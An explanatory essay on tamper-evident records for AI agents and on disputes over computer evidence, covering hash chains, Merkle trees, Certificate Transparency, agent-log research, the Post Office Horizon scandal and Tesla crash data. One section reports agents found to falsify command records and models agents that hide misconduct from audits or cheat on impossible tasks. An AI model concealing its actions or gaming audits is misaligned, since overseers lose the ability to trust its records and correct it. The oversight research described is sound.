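The remedy is to have an outside witness store a checkpoint, which is a small summary of the log. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package for agents in which the witness needs only two numbers, the count of entries and the latest hash. In this example, those numbers are 4 and 15. The edited log ends in 45, so it doesn't match the checkpoint. If the operator instead deletes the £900 payment and rebuilds the chain, the log has three entries and ends in 5, so it doesn't match either.

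A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the witness last stored the numbers after the second payment, the operator can still rewrite the entry for the third without detection. The witness also has to be independent, since one that the operator runs gives a customer no proof that the log is intact. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, makes this point, and it is correct, although he has a commercial interest in it because he intends to fund Halo-record by selling a witness service.

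### Keys that the computer destroys

An intruder who breaks into a computer may want to erase the traces before the next checkpoint. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee worked on protecting earlier log entries from such an intruder, and in 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a full design for a log with this protection.

The computer starts with a secret key, k_1, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The computer uses k_1 to calculate a tag for the first entry, which nobody can forge without the key. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one and destroys the old key:

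k_{i+1} = H(k_i)

A good hash function is impractical to reverse. An intruder who arrives after the fourth payment finds k_5 but can't use it to recover k_3, so they can't forge a tag for an altered third payment. The trusted machine can start from k_1, recreate all the keys and check every tag.

The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log. If only the first two of the four payments remain, both tags are still valid, so the trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it gets the correct count from another source. The intruder can also write false entries using k_5 and later keys. The method gives no protection against an operator who kept a copy of k_1, so it is more useful to a company worried about intruders than to a customer who distrusts the company.

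### Merkle trees

If a log is a hash chain, proving to an outsider that one payment belongs to a log of a million entries may require the operator to supply data for every later entry too. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the proof much shorter. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to build a tamper-evident log with a Merkle tree.

With four payments, the operator first hashes each one to get L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then combines them:

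A = H(L1 || L2)
B = H(L3 || L4)
R = H(A || B)

R is the root, and it depends on all four payments. The witness stores R as the checkpoint.

To prove that the £900 payment is in the log, the operator gives the customer the payment, L4 and A. The customer hashes the payment to get L3, combines it with L4 to get B, combines A with B to get R, and compares the result with the witness's copy. This method, called an inclusion proof, doesn't show the customer the other three payments, and it needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

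A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without any change to its older entries. Suppose the witness stored A when the log had two payments, and the operator now presents R as the root for four. The operator sends B, and the witness checks that A and B combine to give R. If someone had altered either of the first two payments, their combined hash would no longer match A, and the check would fail.

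The operator can pass both proofs and still cheat by keeping two versions of the log and always showing one to the customer and the other to the regulator. Each version is consistent with its own past, so the customer and the regulator will discover the deception only if they compare roots.

### How Certificate Transparency works in practice

The largest public use of these methods is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any authority that browsers trust can generally issue one for any site. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, which let attackers impersonate Google to users in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency so that website owners could see which certificates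 authorities had issued for their sites.

A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, which are Merkle trees run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack these promises. Anyone can download the logs, search them for unexpected certificates and ask for consistency proofs.

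In September 2015, Google found in the logs a google.com certificate that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates, but Google found more after a few minutes of searching the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Outsiders could disprove Symantec's first count only because they had a record that Symantec didn't control.

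The logs help only if someone searches them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of an internet service run by Cloudflare. The certificates had been in the public logs for up to 18 months when Cloudflare learned of them in September 2025, from a message on a mailing list. Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had not covered certificates for numerical addresses, and that its alerts were too noisy to use for all its domains. It found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

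Certificate Transparency has a big advantage over an agent's log because the party that receives a certificate enforces the logging. Major browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged, so an authority has little to gain by leaving one out. A bank could in principle do the same by rejecting an agent's payment unless it came with proof that an independent log already contained it. Most services that agents use today don't require such proof.

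### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype recorder for agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and public checkpoints. Each event has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the rules the software applied, the person who approved the action, the command that ran and what changed. The recorder links each event to the previous one and builds a Merkle tree from every 100 events. It combines the tree's root with the previous checkpoint and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can easily rewrite it.

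The extra work takes very little time.

| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to record an event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The recorder adds about 27 microseconds to a typical event, which is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a website or a database. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the software then had to build the tree and sign the checkpoint. For 100,000 events, storage rises from about 27 to 51 megabytes. These figures come from artificial workloads on one computer. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 38 events from real coding agents, the added time was about 14 microseconds.

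At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With a checkpoint every 100 events and one agent action a second, an operator has up to 100 seconds to rewrite an event before the next checkpoint. A checkpoint every ten events cuts this to ten seconds and raises the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

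The researchers then tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later hash depended on that event. The Merkle tree detected these too. When the researchers created two conflicting versions of the log, only the public checkpoints revealed the conflict. These results follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the prototype works as designed.

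A blockchain is most useful when two organisations are already in dispute and never agreed on a neutral witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if the organisations can agree on a witness in advance. An operator can delay publishing its checkpoints, so somebody has to watch for gaps.

Public checkpoints put only hashes on the blockchain, so an injured person still needs the operator to hand over the logged event and its proof. If the operator has lost the event, the checkpoint can show that a record existed but not what it contained.

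### What the draft standards ask for

Standards bodies have begun to ask for tamper-evident records of what agents do. Engineers from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta submitted a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The July 2026 version requires audit records to be tamper-evident. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one named AIMS (AI Identity Management System).

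The July draft sets seven minimum items for each audit event: the agent's identity; the person or system it acts for; the tool or resource; the requested action and the decision; the time and a reference number; any risk assessment behind the decision; and any later withdrawal of permission. It does not specify a hash chain or an outside witness, and it leaves retention to each operator's security policy. An operator could therefore claim to comply while using a hash chain that it alone holds and can rebuild. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

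Two other drafts focus more on who holds the records. One IETF draft calls for omissions to be detectable and for outsiders to be able to verify the records without the operator's cooperation. The other, an audit architecture, makes independent logging optional.

### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

These methods protect only the entries the software has written. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that showing a log is unaltered therefore can't show that it is complete, and illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents.

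The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao first restates this as a more specific claim that can be checked, that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 was covered by a permission a person had approved beforehand. The permission had to name the recipient and include the attachment's hash. Three separately written records are relevant: the log the agent writes itself, the authorisation server's record of permissions, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

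For one email, the server's log shows that a user approved the recipient and the attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. For another, the agent's log records that someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For a third email, the firm lost the server's log during a storage move, so nobody can tell whether a person gave permission.

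In the last case, the agent's log passes every check, with a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails while the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log reveals the discrepancy, but to show who sent the extra email, it would have to identify the program that sent it as well as the account.

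Zhao proves the general point by comparing two histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, and so are its hashes, its signatures and any checkpoint taken by a witness. An auditor with only this log can't tell which history happened, and so can never confirm that every email had permission.

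The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the agent's log may omit actions but contains no false ones. Faults in the gateway would weaken the auditor's conclusions. The example is a teaching case, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent, but the central argument doesn't depend on an experiment. An outside gate like Khan's could supply the independent record, as long as every email has to pass through it.

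Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, the harness (the software that runs the agent) was the only writer of the record. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain verified all 28 records, although the harness had left out a reply from the model in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half.

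They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent. Most records were sound, but a reader could not tell which ones were misleading.

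Careful reading did not reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to spot the altered copies. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals, so a flag from it was weak evidence of tampering.

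Comparing the record with a second one worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, checking records against this ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. However, they made the alterations and ran the ledger themselves, and an operator who controlled both records could falsify both. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly, so the provider could act as a second source in some disputes, though it might not be neutral if its model was at fault.

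### When an agent has a reason to hide its actions

The agent itself may also interfere with the record. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes a 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, which found that some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show their actions incorrectly.

The economists Gans and Holden built a mathematical model of how audits affect an agent that can hide its misconduct. In the usual economic theory, people break a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so an authority can inspect rarely if it punishes heavily. In the new model, the agent can also put effort into hiding the evidence. More frequent audits deter some violations but make hiding more worthwhile for any agent that still breaks the rules.

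As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty for a violation is 100 and an agent can pay 5 to halve the chance that an audit finds it.

| Gain from the violation | Audits of 5% of actions | Audits of 20% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Violates openly | Obeys |
| 30 | Violates openly | Violates and hides it |

With audits of 5% of actions, the expected penalty is only 5. Hiding a violation would reduce that penalty by 2.5, but the agent would lose 5 by doing so, so neither agent hides. Auditing 20% of actions raises the expected penalty to 20, which deters the agent that would gain 10. The other agent still benefits from violations, and it now benefits from hiding them too, because hiding reduces its expected penalty by 10. Half of the audits that inspect its violations will find nothing, so an auditor who looks only at the results could underestimate the problem.

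A larger penalty can deter both agents as long as some evidence survives. If the penalty is 2,000, an agent that hides its violation still faces an expected penalty of 50 when audits cover only 5% of actions. Courts can't fine people more than they own, but the provider of an AI agent writes the agent's training objective and can set a much higher penalty there. However, if an agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 5, the expected penalty is zero no matter how large the provider makes the penalty, and both agents commit the violation.

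The result that rare audits can deter every type of agent therefore depends on four assumptions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance which actions the provider will audit, the provider can set a strong enough penalty, and the agent understands the scoring and responds to it. Where an agent can erase the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or reducing the gain from misconduct. For example, an agent credited only for finishing a task has a reason to cheat when the task is impossible. Giving it credit for stopping would weaken that reason.

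Gans and Holden's model is theoretical, as Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* emphasises, and they did not test it on working agents. Their working paper has not gone through peer review. A penalty in a training objective shapes an AI system's behaviour only indirectly, so a real agent may not weigh gains and penalties as neatly as the theory assumes. The theory still gives a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't reach them, because an agent that can rewrite its log may mostly learn from frequent audits to rewrite it well.

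### The privacy cost of complete logs

The more complete a log is, the more private data it exposes, and an independent record can add a second copy of that data. Each way of reducing this exposure makes the log less useful to someone.

One way to protect a sensitive value in a log is to store a hash in its place. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing security advice to log a hash or reference number instead of a full access token, the digital key that lets an agent into a service, because a thief could use the full token. Halo-record hashes the details of each action and keeps a short summary with the private parts removed. It recognises private data by common patterns, so it may miss private data that doesn't fit them.

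Hashing also protects short, predictable values poorly. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash all of them and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but an investigator then needs that value to check the entry. If nobody has kept the original data, an investigator can use the hash only to check guesses about what the agent sent.

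Encryption keeps the full content available to people with the key. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of 1,000 and keep the rest encrypted. But the operator chooses which keys to release, and an injured person may not know which events to ask for. Each group of events also has a master key. If a court orders the operator to hand it over, the recipient can read everything in the group, including data about people unconnected to the case.

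An operator can also limit how long it keeps the content. It can delete an old message but keep its hash, and the chain will still verify. With encrypted logs, it can destroy the key, but it must also destroy the group's master key, because anyone with the master key can recreate the key for each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that this may not count as erasure under European privacy law, since the remaining details could identify someone.

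Zhao suggests that a second record should hold only the fields needed to check a particular claim. For the firm's emails, the gateway could keep the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, but not the message itself. Those fields would be enough to show that a fourth email existed. If a client's confidential file went to the wrong address, the client would still need someone to have kept the file, or a copy of it, to hash and compare with the stored hash.

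## The Post Office Horizon records

British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. In many cases, no money was missing. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. The Post Office and Fujitsu, the technology company that supplied Horizon, held the detailed records that might have cleared the defendants.

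### What Horizon recorded and who could see it

The High Court's *Judgment No.2 for case of Alan Bates & Others v Post Office* describes Horizon as an electronic point-of-sale and accounting system that the Post Office introduced in all its branches in about 1999 or 2000. A subpostmaster, the self-employed person in charge of a branch, entered each sale and payment at the counter. Horizon used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and the subpostmaster regularly compared that figure with the cash and stock actually there.

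An error in the calculation could therefore create a debt. Suppose a branch starts the day with £10,000 in cash and its only customer deposits £1,000. If Horizon records the deposit twice, it calculates that the branch should have £12,000, so the branch appears £1,000 short even though no cash is missing. Counting the cash again won't clear the shortfall, because the mistake is in the record.

A branch's own reports went back 42 days in the original system and 60 days in the version that replaced it in 2010. Fujitsu kept a fuller record centrally for years. To see it, the Post Office sent Fujitsu an "audit record query" (ARQ). The resulting ARQ data listed a branch's transactions with the time, counter and user, along with events such as log-ins.

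Subpostmasters couldn't send queries themselves. For much of the period, the Post Office's contract allowed it 720 queries a year, fewer than one for every 15 of its more than 11,000 branches, and it had to pay for any extra queries. This gave the Post Office a financial reason not to look closely at a disputed shortfall, in addition to its interest in collecting the money.

ARQ data could also mislead the people who did see it. In 2012 a customer's bill payment failed partway through at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, and Horizon reversed it automatically. The standard extract did not make clear that the system, not the subpostmaster, had made the reversal. Helen Rose, an analyst at the Post Office, needed Fujitsu's help to find out what had happened. She warned in 2013 that colleagues could misinterpret the same kind of data in prosecutions.

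Better cryptography would not have solved this problem, because the people who needed the log had no right to ask for it. The Post Office, their accuser, decided whether to request the data, for which dates and in how much detail.

### Changes from outside the branch

Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The High Court ruled on Horizon in December 2019, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had publicly denied as late as 2015 that anyone could do this.

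Whether an inserted transaction was recognisable depended on how Fujitsu inserted it. In the original system, a transaction inserted through the central servers carried a counter number above 32, which showed that it came from outside the branch. But Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, told the court that staff could also insert transactions through a counter in the branch. These transactions looked like the subpostmaster's own. A Fujitsu witness who had disputed parts of Roll's account later accepted that this was possible.

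A hash chain would not have exposed such an entry, because the system would have hashed it like any other. The remaining safeguard was a record of what Fujitsu's staff did with their access, and that record was poor. A Fujitsu design document from 2002 described support staff as having unrestricted and unaudited access to the system, including the computers in branches. The logs of privileged access that the court considered began only in 2009. Until July 2015 they showed when staff logged on and off but not what they did in between.

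Support staff needed some way to repair faulty data, just as an agent's operator needs an override. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. One option was for Fujitsu to write a corrected value directly into the branch accounts. The meeting notes recorded the risk that this could lead to questions about tampering.

Without a log of what Fujitsu's staff did, neither side could rule out that they had altered a particular branch's accounts. That matters even if no one proves they did. A tachograph handles this problem better because it records each workshop's changes. The equivalent for an AI agent is a separate log of everything administrators do to the agent, its limits and its records, kept where those administrators can't edit it.

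### What a defendant could prove

Seema Misra ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial in 2010, but the court let the case go ahead without the extra records. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while eight weeks pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in April 2021.

Subpostmasters could face the same difficulty in civil cases. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, from Bridlington in Yorkshire, over shortfalls in his branch. The judge held in 2007 that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial. He lost and went bankrupt.

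Both needed evidence of faults in a system they could see only from the counter. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the public inquiry heard that the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster would not notice, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and found that in many of those cases the Post Office had not even obtained the ARQ data.

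Counts of the convictions differ. The Ministry of Justice says only "hundreds", while Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 between 2000 and 2015. The 700 figure seems to cover only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Including cases brought by other authorities, the total is more than 900. By January 2024, individual appeals had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law.

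Many more people lost money without being convicted. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that about £1.73 billion had been paid to over 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026. Horizon is still running. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reported in July 2026 that the Post Office had extended the Horizon contract to March 2027 and the public inquiry was still under way.

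### The presumption that the computer was right

English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change this rule, summarises it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer's output inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault hadn't affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. The presumption began to apply in 2000, as Horizon was arriving in branches.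 The Post Office had supported the change, according to Solicitors Journal.

If a defendant shows that the computer may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was. The defendant needs some evidence to show this, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. For a subpostmaster, that evidence was in Fujitsu's fault reports and audit store.

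Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that most come from what the operator typed in. If both assumptions were true, the person at the counter would be well placed to challenge the record, but the only visible sign of a Horizon bug was often a wrong total.

It isn't clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. Castleton had to disprove the accounts because he had signed them. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, because the courts had made it easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's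 tills were working properly, and someone from Fujitsu could have given similar evidence about Horizon.

The presumption probably did its damage indirectly, by giving the Post Office no reason to examine Horizon before prosecuting and by making requests for the system's records look speculative.

### Keeping it or replacing it

The main argument for keeping the presumption is that trials would take much longer without it. Almost every criminal case now includes some computer evidence, and prosecutors would have to prove each time that the phone, the camera and the database all worked. The government made this argument in April 2024, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, quoted the argument in 2026 and drew the opposite conclusion, that computer evidence is too pervasive to leave unexamined.

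The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, which announced the call for evidence, makes a stronger case for caution. It attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but it also accepts that a change would put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence. A prosecutor who had to show that a system worked would at least have to ask for its fault reports.

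Jo Hamilton, a former subpostmaster whose conviction the Court of Appeal overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to show that the computer was working, rather than the accused having to show that it was faulty at a particular moment.

The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output. The reform would cover accounting systems like Horizon but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, on the grounds that a device merely captures them. This distinction is hard to apply, because a breathalyser uses software to turn a sensor's signal into an alcohol level, and an AI agent's log may contain both a captured email and the software's record of why it allowed the agent to send it.

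The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and courts now use AI systems whose outputs are only probable. Such a system can give a wrong answer without having a fault, which complicates the idea of a computer that works properly.

### Reform by late 2026

The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and that promise was still on its web page in 2026, after the government that launched the call had left office. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that he thought the subject had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category.

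Members of the Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment in February 2026 would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti brought a revised version in March, which Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) sets out in full. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

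This addresses much of the worry about delay, since most computer evidence would go unchallenged. It does less for someone in Misra's position, because a defendant who can't see the system's records may struggle to persuade a court that a challenge is reasonable. According to Hansard, Kidron raised the same problem when she asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A new burden of proof would help most if it came with a right to see the logs, or a rule that counts against a party that withholds them.

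In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot read out examples from a letter the minister had sent him. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a statutory process for authentication. He added that criminal justice still functioned in those countries.

After meeting the minister, Arbuthnot believed that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than a new statute. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, saying that the details of the rules would matter. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, and Parliament has left the presumption in place.

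The ministry's call for evidence had covered only criminal cases, and Arbuthnot asked the minister to follow up with the civil rules. Rules for criminal courts would not have helped Castleton and would not help someone who sues the operator of an AI agent for damages.

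## Crash data held by carmakers

The subpostmasters blamed the Post Office and Fujitsu, which held the Horizon records. After a car crash, the injured person may blame the driver, the driver may blame the car, and the manufacturer may blame the driver. The record may be in the wreck, in a police store or on the manufacturer's servers. American, EU and German law differ on who gets crash data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash, the most useful record was one that none of these laws covers well.

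### Three rules for crash data

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings when it detects a crash. The American and EU rules apply to this recorder, while the German rule applies to a separate record of whether the driver or an automated system was in control.

| | United States | European Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car records | Speed, braking and accelerator position for about five seconds before a crash, seatbelt use and the force of the impact | Similar data, plus the state of the car's safety systems | Time and position whenever control changes hands, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault |
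| How long the data last | No set period, but the recorder must lock the data if an airbag goes off | No set period; the recorder overwrites old data | Six months, or three years if the car was in an accident |
| Who can get the data | The owner or lessee; anyone else needs consent, a court order or another exception | National authorities, for accident research and analysis | Traffic authorities, and third parties who need the data for a claim |

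The American rule comes from the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns for Data Collected* lists five exceptions to the owner's control: a court or similar authority orders access, the owner or lessee consents, federal law authorises an investigation, medical staff need the data after a crash, or safety researchers use the data without revealing whose it is. An injured pedestrian will usually need either a court order or the owner's consent, which an owner who was driving has good reason to refuse. Hirst Applegate, a law firm, notes that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who may not have owned the car at the time of the crash. An insurer that takes over the wreck might be able to consent.

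Federal rules also require manufacturers to make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available, so the owner does not need the manufacturer's help. But Amundsen Davis' *That Data is Mine* explains that the Act allows access only to readings from just before and during a crash, not to audio or video. The Act also gives the owner no explicit right to data that the car has sent to its manufacturer.

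The EU's Regulation 2019/2144 has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The recorder must not store anything that could identify the individual car or its owner, including the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number. This protects drivers' privacy while still letting authorities use the data to check whether a type of braking system works. However, the regulation gives injured people no right to the data, and it doesn't make clear whether an expert may read the recorder for a damages case. Injured people have to rely on national court procedure or the EU's separate disclosure rules for product claims.

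Germany is the only one of the three to give the injured person a direct claim to the data. Section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, which dates from 2017, places a duty on the car's keeper, the person who runs the car and pays for it. The keeper must have the data passed to a third party who shows both that the car was involved in an accident and that the data are necessary to pursue, settle or defend a claim arising from it. Hoeren, in *§ 63a StVG und die Datenverarbeitung bei Kraftfahrzeugen*, notes that the third party may receive the data only for that claim. The injured person doesn't have to sue first or prove that anyone was at fault.

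The three-year limit is slightly too short for this purpose. Claims in Germany normally expire three years after the end of the year in which the injured person learned of them, so a crash in March 2026 could support a claim until the end of 2029, but the car's data would be due for deletion in March 2029. The 2017 law also left the questions of where the data should be stored, and by whom, to later regulations.

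Section 63a currently covers very few cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), it applies only to Level 3 systems. These drive the car in certain conditions and let the driver stop watching the road until the system prompts them to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for such systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

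### What the car sent to Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controls the car's speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, as The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) recounts. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

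Both were affected parties who had not chosen to use Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case as the first of its kind in which the victim was a third party.

In one lawsuit, a crashed Tesla had produced much more data than an event data recorder would have saved. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that after a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles the relevant data into a package called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla's servers unpack it, and staff can use it to make an "augmented video" of what the car detected, how it processed that information and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. The car in this case also kept separate log data, which the plaintiffs said included radar readings from the two minutes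 before the crash.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article, Thadani and Siddiqui use court records to trace what happened to the snapshot. The car uploaded it immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. Moments later, the car "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Testimony described this as standard practice for Teslas. The car's owner and the police were therefore left with a copy that the car could overwrite at any time, while Tesla had one on its servers.

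### What Tesla told the police and the plaintiffs

About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other, the Autopilot unit, contained the snapshot. A Tesla lawyer had arranged the visit. Riso testified that a technician downloaded some data to a thumb drive and told him the data were "corrupted" before handing back the drive.

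The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew this part of his testimony after finding contradictory evidence, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the unit on could start automatic processes, including software updates, that might overwrite the snapshot. Riso's force then kept both computers for five years without having the snapshot. Having the computers did not help the police because they relied on Tesla to read the data.

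Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. From May 2023, they asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its servers using two reference numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the journey. When neither produced a result, Tesla concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

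Those searches could not establish that, because a search by number misses any package whose reference numbers have been lost or removed, even if the data are still there. The plaintiffs could not check the servers themselves, and in May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

### How an outsider recovered the snapshot

In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. They hired a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The hacker objected strongly because this could destroy the evidence, and the two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy of the unit's memory.

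In October 2024, five and a half years after the crash, he found the data within minutes. They were still marked for deletion but had not been overwritten. He also found the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Although it was not made for this purpose, the confirmation proved to an outsider that the record existed when Tesla said it did not, as a witness's checkpoint can for a hash chain.

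The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make their own augmented video, which they played to the jury. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The plaintiffs also claimed that the separate log data showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact.

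Both sides said the video supported them. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention, and that Tesla therefore had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case. He called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and said a "perfect storm" had stopped Tesla from finding the data.

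### Negligence, and the price of it

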